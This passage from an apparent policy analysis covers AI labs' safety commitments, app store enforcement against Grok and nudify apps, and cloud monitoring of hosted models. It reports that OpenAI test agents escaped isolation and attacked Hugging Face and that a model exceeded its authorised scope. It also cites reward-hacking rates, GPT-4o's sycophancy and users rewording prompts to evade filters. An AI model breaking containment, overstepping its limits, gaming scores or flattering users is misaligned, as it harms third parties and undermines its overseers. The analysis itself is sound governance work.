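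Anthropic's explanation is that a careful developer that stopped alone would achieve little. Others would carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

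The argument is partly convincing, because a pause by one company gains little time if another reaches the same capability a few weeks later. However, any company could make the same argument, since each can believe that the world is safer if it leads. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of a problem.

Zvi's commentary on the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus. If this one person's recollection is accurate, outsiders had good reason to treat the pledge as binding. The change also makes any new promise from Anthropic less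 useful, since other companies and regulators now know that Anthropic may withdraw it when keeping it becomes burdensome.

### Why a lab might rush

A simple game shows why even a developer that cares about safety might release a model too early. Labs A and B each have a new model and must either test it fully or rush it out. The numbers are invented and show how much each lab values each outcome.

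| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests fully | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| Lab A rushes | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests fully, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 2 by testing. The same is true for B, so each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both rush and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

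Now suppose any lab that rushes faces a penalty of 3. Rushing then brings 8 − 3 = 5 against a lab that tests and 3 − 3 = 0 against a lab that rushes, while testing brings 6 and 2. Both labs therefore test. The calculation is the same whether the penalty comes from a regulator, a court, a platform or angry customers.

The penalty has to exceed 2 for testing to be the better choice whatever the other lab does. With a penalty of 1.5, a lab would rush if its rival tests (6.5 instead of 6) but test if its rival rushes (2 instead of 1.5), so one lab would probably rush while the other tested. The labs will also discount a penalty they may escape. If an authority catches only one rushed release in ten, it has to charge 30 for the penalty to average 3.

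The conscience of a lab's leaders works in the same way. If they dislike rushing enough to count it as a loss of 1, rushing against a careful competitor still gets them 7, compared with 6 for testing, so their concern is real but too weak to change what they do. If only A's leaders have a strong conscience, or only A binds itself with a pledge, A tests and gets 2 while B rushes and gets 8. These payoffs illustrate Anthropic's argument against unilateral commitments.

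The labs might also escape the dilemma because they meet repeatedly. Suppose each tests as long as the other does, and rushes forever after the other has rushed once. If *d* is how much a lab values the next round compared with the present one, continued testing is worth at least as much as rushing when

6 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 8 + 3*d* / (1 − *d*), which gives *d* ≥ 0.4.

A lab that cares about the next round at least 40% as much as this one therefore has no reason to break the truce. But the truce holds only if each lab can tell whether the other has tested properly, which is difficult from outside. Independent evaluators working inside the labs make this easier, and Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has now agreed to at least some form of this. The truce is harder to keep with more competitors, because any one of them can end it.

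The game doesn't measure how strong the real incentive to rush is. A rushed model may embarrass its maker, so the true value of rushing may be lower than 8. The table also leaves out everyone except the labs. Even if both labs get 6 and are content, they may have tested too little to protect the public, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

### Hasty releases and missing reports

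On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Its release process had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

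OpenAI quickly reversed its decision, and the risk was of individual harm rather than a catastrophe. But the episode shows how a company deciding whether to release a model can favour measurements over people's judgment. The testers had noticed the problem, but they had only an impression of it, and the measurements were favourable.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from the same month that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, testers who once had months were getting days. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. This is plausible for tests a computer can run, and OpenAI's framework relies heavily on such tests to keep up with frequent releases. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, mainly because people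 need time to grow cells, and a company can't remove that delay through automation.

Developers have also released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety documentation in August. When a report is late, nobody outside the company can check the decision until millions of people may already be using the model, even if the company did run the tests.

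The most serious failure happened before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with refusals weakened for the test. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hilbert appears to describe the same incident.

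Hugging Face detected the intruder, contained it and disclosed the breach. OpenAI established only afterwards that its own models were responsible, although it should have been able to see everything its agents were doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as internal use of frontier models and major training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools.

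The incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI had already built a Critical model without saying so. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), one expert thought that it had, on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and it did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. Fortune also pointed out that the wording is open to dispute. A model that breaks into one company has not shown that it can exploit flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems. But a threshold gives little warning if people still disagree about whether a model has crossed it after such an attack.

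This failure is harder to blame on a hurried release, because the agents did their damage while OpenAI was testing a model at full strength before deciding what to do with it, as its framework calls for. The framework applies most of its safeguards at release. It requires some for large-scale internal use when a model reaches the High capability level, and more during development only at the Critical level.

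### When developers have slowed down

OpenAI's actions after the break-in are the best evidence against the charge that it doesn't care. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, and let work resume case by case. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until late August, and admitted to "great cost and delays". Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their work to meet the new requirements before proceeding, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

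On September 20, another model in training got limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards, and said it now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access.

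These decisions lost OpenAI money and time, and a company indifferent to safety would probably not have shelved a finished model. But they don't prove that OpenAI is careful enough. The August pause followed a public scandal, so it is hard to tell whether the company was concerned about safety or protecting its reputation. OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. It soon had another model to sell, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by November 19 according to Zvi's *AI #195*, less than two months after the news about GPT-6.1.

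Astra's release gives mixed evidence of how far the framework controls OpenAI. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 18, 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be at that level and was only then rewriting its rules. OpenAI imposed stricter security on Astra and paused work that did not meet the new requirements, but let compliant work continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test the model before release. It was up to OpenAI itself to judge whether these measures satisfied the rule to halt development until adequate standards existed. On September 29, nearly four weeks after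 it began releasing Astra, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. The institute's researchers collected public documents and the companies' survey answers up to June 3, and sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

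Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C− in existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling extremely capable AI. The index's panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause.

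The reviewers urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of internal use before widespread use begins. The second recommendation, made before the Hugging Face break-in, now looks perceptive. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure that linked crossing a threshold to a release decision.

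There are reasons to treat the grades with caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and several panel members are prominent critics of the industry. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's clause on rivals permits less than that, because it forbids a change that would meaningfully increase the overall risk. Still, the panel examined far more evidence than most outsiders do, and readers can easily confirm its complaint about broken pause commitments from the companies' own documents.

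The companies have said little in public about the grades. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, in December 2025. Google DeepMind told Reuters at the time that it would keep improving safety as its models became more capable, while xAI sent what looked like an automated reply: "Legacy media lies." Neither addressed a particular grade.

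A company's grade for its safety practices also doesn't measure how its models behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested models directly for a tracker described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One set of tests measured how often a model exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google did worse than xAI on these tests, although its safety practices earned a much higher grade. But Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, so a single behavioural test can't establish that a company is careful.

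### The case for learning through release

Developers have a serious argument for releasing models before they fully understand them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that releasing increasingly capable systems gradually gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets the developer learn from mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. Tests before release also cannot anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask.

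The argument is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of seeing even one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). After release, a million conversations would contain about 100. The GPT-4o update fits this case reasonably well, since OpenAI understood how bad the problem was only after many people had used the model, and it could then restore the earlier version.

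Learning through release works if the early failures are small, someone notices them, and the developer can reverse the decision. Those conditions often hold for rude answers and bad advice, though a user seriously harmed before the correction doesn't benefit from what the company learns. They hold much less well for a new biological weapon, because the first failure might be catastrophic. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Staged access is a sensible compromise, because vetted users can expose some problems before the public can exploit them, but they won't behave quite like attackers.

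### Lack of concern, lack of knowledge and competitive pressure

A developer may make a bad decision because it doesn't know about a danger, because it fears losing to a rival, or because it doesn't care enough. People who accuse developers of not caring enough often treat every bad decision as evidence of it. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would have changed the decision. Better tests would help a company that didn't know about the danger, and a company worried about rivals would slow down if they did. A company that didn't care enough would go on cutting corners even if it knew the danger and had no competitors.

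The most likely explanation for the late and missing safety reports seems to be weak concern, at least for outside scrutiny. A company knows which tests it has run, and publishing the results costs little compared with training a model. Competition may explain an early release date, but it hardly explains why the company can't publish the report the same day.

OpenAI made its decision about GPT-4o partly out of ignorance, because it had no test for flattery. But its testers had given it a reason to look further, and it preferred the evidence that favoured release. The monitoring gap before the Hugging Face break-in also came partly from ignorance, because OpenAI misjudged which work was dangerous. Yet about five weeks after the attack it had a much broader monitoring system in place, which suggests that the main obstacle had been cost and effort rather than technical impossibility.

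Anthropic says it dropped its pause pledge because of competition, and the game shows that this can be a rational response. But competition doesn't excuse everything. OpenAI paused training in August before the leading labs had agreed on any slowdown, so a company near the front can stop for at least a couple of weeks despite competition. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also noted that the public policy positions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not match their stated safety commitments. A company that felt trapped by competition would have good reason to support rules that also bind its competitors.

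On this record, it is fair to say that the leading developers care about preventing catastrophe, but not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on safeguards and sometimes give up revenue for safety. But they decide for themselves when a safeguard is good enough, and they have loosened their own rules or moved ahead of them when following them would have been expensive. The case against xAI is stronger because the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

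A penalty for rushing would give both unconcerned and pressured companies a reason to test, but it wouldn't identify which dangers to test for. Independent auditors could help with that, and could also let each lab verify that the others are testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House, which had already obtained a voluntary safety accord from six technology companies, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay those auditors, the auditors will have an incentive to find fewer problems.

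## What app stores can do about a dangerous chatbot

An app store can penalise a developer by removing its app, which cuts the developer off from many customers. In 2026, Apple and Google came under pressure to remove "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude or sexual images, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time made similar pictures. These images harm individuals rather than causing a catastrophe, but the stores' response is a useful guide to how they might handle a more dangerous product, because nude pictures are among the easiest violations to recognise.

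### From submission to removal

To get into Apple's store, a developer has to submit a finished app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (February 6, 2026) also require the developer to provide a demonstration account if users need to log in, keep the app's servers running during the review, and explain any feature that isn't obvious. Apple scans the app for malware, and a reviewer examines it.

The developer also answers questions that determine the app's age rating. Apple asks for honest answers but relies heavily on what developers tell it. Google also relies heavily on developers' answers, although a Google spokesperson has pointed out that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play.

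Apple's reviewers have wide discretion. The guidelines bar content that is "just plain creepy", and their test for what crosses the line is a Supreme Court justice's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". This discretion lets Apple act on a new kind of harm before anyone has written a rule against it, but it also makes decisions hard to predict, as Blix found when Apple held up BlueMail.

After Apple rejects an app, the developer can discuss the problem with the reviewers, change the app or appeal. Apple can also remove an app from the store and, for serious or repeated violations, close the developer's account. The developer can get the account back if they submit a plan for improvement and Apple approves it and confirms the changes. In June 2026, Apple extended this approach to individual apps. It could now remove those without a plan for fixing content violations, according to MacRumors'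 *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

### What the rules say about AI-generated images

By January 2026, Google Play's rules already banned apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke. Apple's guidelines had no such clause at the time. They prohibited "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and required apps with user-generated content to filter it, let people report it and block abusive users.

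On October 16, 2026, Apple made its App Store rules on user-generated content more specific. TuttoTech's *Apple cambia le regole dell’App Store* (2026) reports that they now explicitly cover apps that create material, including with AI, and name nonconsensual intimate images. Developers must prevent such images and remove them without waiting for a complaint. Developers who lack adequate safeguards or ignore a warning may be in breach of Apple's code of conduct.

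A second change targets developers who hide features from Apple's reviewers. Some submit a harmless photo editor and switch on an undressing feature after Apple approves it, which Apple calls "bait-and-switch". Apple had long prohibited hidden features, but under a new section, 2.5.19, a developer who tries to conceal one in the app's code will lose both the app and the account. According to TuttoTech, it is unclear how closely Apple will inspect the code, or whether its automated checks will flag ordinary compression as concealment.

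Apple has a large problem with disguised apps. In the previous year, its reviewers found hidden features in 22,000 submissions, according to Clubic's *Apple bannit de l'App Store les fonctions cachées*. Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that became tools for fraud after its reviewers had approved them as games or utilities. In July 2026, the news site 9to5Mac found dozens of betting services in Apple's Brazilian store. They looked like ordinary games to anyone outside Brazil, so a reviewer in California could have tested one without seeing any betting.

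Clearer app store rules will probably help less than it seems. Google already had its explicit ban in January, when an advocacy group found 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. If unclear rules were the main obstacle, Google should have had far fewer of these apps than Apple.

### What a developer can change after approval

A thorough reviewer might find a feature hidden in an app's code, but most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from a model that runs in a data centre. The developer can replace that model or loosen its filters without sending Apple anything. Apple forbids apps to download code that changes their features, but a new model on a server doesn't require new code on the phone. OpenAI could release and withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o this way.

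Apple requires developers to describe "all new features, functionality, and product changes" to its reviewers. That requirement might cover a new model, but developers give these descriptions when they submit a version of the app, and they can change the model between submissions. To catch such changes, a store would have to test chatbots repeatedly after approving them, preferably from accounts that developers can't identify as the store's.

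### Grok

Grok is available as a separate app and inside the social network X, both of which Elon Musk controls. In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some pictures showed people in transparent clothing, effectively nude, according to PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X*.

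X first responded by limiting image generation in replies on the network to paying subscribers. Subscribers and people who used the separate Grok app could still make the pictures. On January 9, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until X had dealt with the violations, and to answer in writing by January 23.

The senators argued that the images plainly broke the stores' rules. They also noted that Apple and Google had quickly removed ICEBlock and Red Dot, apps that lawfully tracked immigration enforcement, when the Department of Homeland Security asked them to. Apple and Google defend their control over apps against competition complaints by saying that it keeps users safe. The senators' most pointed argument in their letter was that inaction over Grok would "undermine your claims in public and in court",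 according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026).

Apple made no public comment, but it was already negotiating with xAI or soon would be. NBC News later obtained Apple's reply to the senators, and MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* summarises it. Apple had found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines and had demanded a plan for moderating content. xAI submitted a fix, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough". Apple then warned that it would remove Grok unless xAI did more. After further exchanges, it decided a later version had improved enough and approved it.

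Governments were acting in the same weeks. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published on January 27 by the advocacy group Tech Transparency Project, mentions several of their measures.

| When (2026) | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| By January 9 | X | Limits image generation in replies to paying users |
| January 9 | Three US senators | Ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok |
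| January | Apple | Tells xAI that it will remove Grok unless the images stop |
| By late January | Ofcom (Britain's media regulator), the European Commission and California's attorney general | Open investigations |
| By late January | Indonesia | Becomes the first country to block Grok |
| By late January | X | Says it will stop Grok from editing people into revealing clothes |

On this evidence, MacRumors gives Apple too much credit by calling it "the instigator of the changes". The account comes from Apple's letter to senators who had accused it of ignoring the problem. MacRumors says Apple made its threat in January but doesn't give the day, so its account can't establish whether Apple acted before the regulators. The senators' letter can't have prompted the first change, because X had already restricted the feature when they wrote it.

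Apple's letter gives better evidence of a direct effect on the product than the opening of an investigation does, because Apple told xAI that a particular version was inadequate and xAI responded with another. An investigation may eventually lead to a fine or a binding order, but opening one doesn't oblige a company to change anything immediately. Indonesia's block, like Apple's threat, had immediate consequences for xAI. Because so many demands arrived together, it is impossible to say how much each one contributed to the improvement.

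NBC found far fewer sexual deepfakes on X than before, but it also found that Grok could still make similar images and that some users had changed their prompts to get around the safeguards. In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* found in tests that Grok's iPhone and Android apps both refused to undress women in uploaded photographs. Both sets of findings could be right if Grok's filters stopped plain requests but not cleverly worded ones. X said that it prohibited such images and that xAI analysed attempts to evade its safeguards.

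The same investigation found that an iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat sent users' photographs to xAI and produced a topless picture when a tester asked for one. Its developer in Tokyo confirmed that the app used Grok and said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He then tightened the settings. A store that wants to control a model therefore has to find every app that uses it. Apple had made xAI improve its own app, but another app in the same store could still use xAI's technology to make the images Apple had objected to.

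Apple's decision to negotiate with xAI may look like special treatment for a famous company, although xAI was also suing Apple under antitrust law. Apple told CNBC the same month that it had also warned some small developers to fix their undressing apps. But it had removed 28 other small undressing apps, while X and Grok both stayed in the store.

### How researchers found the nudify apps

The stores have often acted only after outsiders pointed out a particular app. In 2024, Apple removed three deepfake apps after 404 Media sent it links, and members of Congress wrote that it was "concerning that Apple was not able to identify the apps on their own". The Tech Transparency Project investigated three times in 2026, and each time the stores removed more apps.

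In all three tests, the testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her or put her face on a naked body. The samples and results differed a good deal between tests.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Top results for terms such as "nudify", plus apps from a CNBC list | Top 10 results for each of 7 terms | Top 15 results for each of 14 terms, using four accounts for a 13-year-old |
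| Apps counted | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 18 of 46 Apple, 20 of 49 Google | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removals reported | Apple 28, Google 31 | Apple 15, Google 7 | Apple 25, Google 6 (by September 28) |

In the April test, about 40% of the apps found by searching for words like "undress" could undress women. That figure doesn't apply to image apps in general. The testers chose those words to learn what a person looking for such an app would find, and the method is sound for that purpose. The results are bad for both companies. Their search boxes suggested further terms that led to more of these apps. Three of the Apple searches also returned an advertisement for one as the top result, and Apple sells and places those advertisements itself.

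One of the advertised apps was Movely. In December 2025, a Pennsylvania mother named Morgan Dorfman learned that a pupil had allegedly used it to make sexual videos of her daughter and five other girls. Four months later, Apple's store was advertising Movely to people who searched for "adult AI". Dorfman later found that the app was gone from the store, but the copy on her phone still worked and she was still paying for her subscription, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026).

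For its October investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one of each. By then both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the testers got around this by searching for innocent phrases such as "AI photo editor".

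Parental controls made a clear difference only at Apple. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reported that the Apple account with controls could get 24 of the apps, while the one without could get 61. At Google the numbers were 51 with controls and 47 without. The controls let a parent approve apps rated suitable for a 13-year-old, so they fail if the developer has described the app inaccurately. One face-swapping app that could make nude images had a 4+ rating. According to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards*, its developer said it had since submitted an 18+ version and added checks.

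Some apps improved after the first investigation. DreamFace had made a topless video in January, but by April it would only put the woman in a bikini. Bizo Mobile, which makes a dressing-up app, released a stronger filter for Android on the day it replied to the testers, but said the iPhone version would take longer. WonderSnap's iPhone version refused a request that its Android version had carried out. A fix for one store's version may therefore not reach the other store's users.

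### What the $3.9 billion measures

The October revenue figure has caused some confusion. The Tech Transparency Project identified 135 apps and added up their worldwide revenue, as estimated by the app analytics company AppMagic. The total covers all the apps' features, so it isn't the amount people paid to undress somebody. It also isn't the amount Apple and Google received.

Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, makes the second mistake by writing that the two companies had made $3.9 billion in revenue from such apps. The stores take up to 30% of what users spend inside an app. If all the money had passed through them at the highest rate, their share would have been

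$3.9 billion × 0.30 = $1.17 billion.

The app stores' actual share is probably smaller, because some sales may carry a lower rate. The part that came from sexual images is smaller still, and nobody has published a conclusive estimate of it.

The total also grew suspiciously fast. The 64 apps on the January list (47 + 55, minus 38 that were in both stores) had earned an average of $1.8 million each, while the 135 on the October list had earned an average of $29 million. A boom in deepfakes could explain part of the increase, but the wider search terms are more likely to explain most of it. A search for "AI photo editor" will return popular general-purpose tools, and one of those could earn more than dozens of small undressing apps combined.

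The definition was also broad enough to include apps that could show a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and the group did not specify how many of the 135 could produce full nudity. Apple's spokesman, Adam Dema, objected that some were mainstream editing tools that "do not have nudification or deepfake capabilities". His objection to the label has some merit, but people can still use such an app to humiliate a classmate by showing her in lingerie without her consent.

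Sherman gives Grok as an example of the apps behind the $3.9 billion, but the total may not include it, because the Tech Transparency Project left Grok out of its April count when the app refused the testers' requests. The January figure of $117 million is a better guide to the size of the trade in undressing apps because the search was narrower. A 30% share of that would have brought the stores at most about $35 million. Even that amount gives them a financial reason to look less hard for these apps, especially when they also sell the advertisements.

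### The senators' second letter

In November 2026, the same three senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta to ask why the companies' enforcement had "failed", according to Eslinger (2026) in *Tech Giants In Senators' Crosshairs Over 'Nudify' Apps Surge*. They also asked the companies to explain by December 9 how they vet AI image tools and enforce age limits.

In response, Apple told The Guardian that it bans nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review. It said it had removed 28 of the apps in the October report before receiving it, and that the researchers had used older software without its current safeguards, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Newer parental controls may well work better, but they wouldn't explain why the apps were in the store or why removed apps kept working on the test phones.

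Wyden's office wants Apple to keep checking apps after it approves them. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found that some developers hid their apps' sexual features from Apple and Google while openly advertising them on Meta's platforms, according to UA.News' *US senators rebuke Apple and Google over weak child protection*. Apple could catch those developers with little effort by looking at their advertisements.

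Digital Trends' *Apple is tightening App Store rules to stop AI apps* describes a demand by San Francisco's city attorney that Apple and Google remove such apps. Apple announced its stricter October rules about three months after that demand and three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered. It is harder to see who would apply the same pressure over a chatbot that could help someone build a biological weapon, because journalists can't safely demonstrate that failure with a few screenshots.

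### Weapons and cyberattacks

Apple could also use the powers it has over Grok and the nudify apps against a chatbot that could help kill people. Its guidelines prohibit depictions that "encourage illegal or reckless use of weapons", and they allow Apple to reject an app that "risks physical harm". In the February version of the guidelines, the rule on physical harm, unlike the rule on pornography, also covered iPhone apps that people in the European Union get from outside Apple's store.

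Apple lacks a way of knowing that a chatbot is dangerous. An app reviewer can recognise a nude picture without training, but only a specialist can judge whether a chatbot's instructions for growing a virus would work. Apple's account of its review process covers malware, crashes, content and privacy, but doesn't describe anything like the tests AI developers run for biological or cyber capabilities. Reviewers also get only the public version of the chatbot, which may refuse to do things the model is capable of.

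A store could still refuse apps that advertise a lack of safeguards. A deployer might put an unrestricted model behind a simple interface and sell it as a chatbot without filters, much as Uncensored AI did. Reviewers could ask which model such an app uses and what safeguards it has, and they wouldn't need to know any virology to refuse it. Refusing these apps would make dangerous help a little harder to find for people who act on impulse.

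Removing a major chatbot would be a much cruder measure, because it would inconvenience a great many ordinary users while somebody planning an attack could still open the chatbot's website. Apple reminds developers in its guidelines that if their apps don't suit the store, "there is always the open Internet". People who had already installed the app could probably keep using it, as the testers did with the nudify apps, unless the developer shut down its servers.

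Threatening to remove an app may do more good than removing it. If the threat leads a developer to strengthen the filters on its servers, the change can also protect people who use the chatbot's website or another brand of phone. The Grok dispute suggests that a developer may give in to such a threat. But Apple could tell xAI what was wrong because the offending pictures were widely posted on X. To make a similar demand about weapons, Apple would need to learn of the danger from the developer, a government or an independent evaluator.

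Apple already relies on outside experts for some medical apps. It accepts drug dosage calculators only from drug manufacturers, hospitals, universities and certain other approved bodies, or with the approval of a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Gambling apps must be licensed wherever people use them. Apple could similarly require proof of an independent safety audit before listing the most capable chatbots. Its reviewers would then only have to check that the audit was genuine and covered the model in use, and the developer would have to report any change to the model. Somebody else would first have to decide what the audit should test and who was qualified to carry it out.

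## What cloud providers, model hosts and investors can do

An app store that asked for proof of a safety audit would rely on someone else's findings about the model. A cloud provider is more directly involved, because the model runs on its machines and users' requests pass through them. A site that hosts models for download holds the files, and a large investor may have some say in how a developer behaves. But cloud companies promise customers to limit their monitoring, hosts can't recall files that people have already copied, and investors usually make money when a model goes on sale.

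### Who watches a model sold through another company's cloud

When a company builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs the model in its own data centres and promises that customers' prompts and the model's answers "are NOT available to OpenAI". Microsoft is therefore responsible for catching misuse on Azure, even though OpenAI probably knows more than anyone about how people misuse its models.

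Microsoft checks for misuse in two ways. A filter checks each prompt and answer. A second system looks for signs of repeated abuse across a customer's requests and may select a sample for review if it finds any. Software, including language models, reviews the sample by default, and Microsoft employees may then read it. They can open only material that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access. If the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Microsoft can slow the customer's access or suspend the account.

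The second system matters more for preventing a catastrophe, because it could detect someone who rewords a blocked request a hundred times. However, Microsoft stores records for human review separately for each customer's account, so it may need the deployer's help to find the person responsible.

Some customers can also opt out of part of the monitoring. If Microsoft approves the request, it stops storing their prompts for human review, although software may still check prompts as they arrive. In 2025, Microsoft warned that detecting abuse "may be less accurate" without human reviewers. Customers can have good reasons to opt out. A hospital, for example, may not want strangers reading about its patients. But Microsoft vets the company that applies, and the dangerous person may be one of that company's users or an employee with a stolen password.

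Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even by accident. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers and logs only whether the model is fit to deploy. That protects the customer's secrets, but it leaves an investigator with little evidence if the test was wrong.

In 2025, Amazon's documentation for Bedrock described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no employee reading prompts or answers. Amazon could question a customer about suspected misuse and suspend one that would not cooperate. Google reserved the right to log prompts that its automated checks found suspicious, with exemptions for some customers. On paper, Microsoft's default allowed the most human scrutiny of the three. Such rankings date quickly, as Microsoft's change log lists five revisions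 between June 2023 and October 2025.

All three providers can cut off a customer, but none of them sees everything a determined person does. If OpenAI bans someone from ChatGPT, that person could continue in an app that runs on Azure, and Microsoft would not know about the ban unless OpenAI told it. The companies could narrow this gap by sharing warnings about banned users and new methods of attack, without sharing everyone's conversations.

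### Making cloud companies check on developers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a larger role for cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The proposal focuses on customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model or run one on a large scale. Services that only rent out ready-made models fall outside its definition of a compute provider, so it is not mainly about monitoring what people ask a chatbot. They compare the proposal to rules that require banks and airlines to check who their customers are, keep records, and turn some people away.

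Under the proposal, a cloud company would have four jobs:

- as a securer, it would protect a developer's model from theft and its data centres from attack;
- as a record keeper, it would keep track of who used how much computing power, so that investigators could trace a model to a company after an incident;
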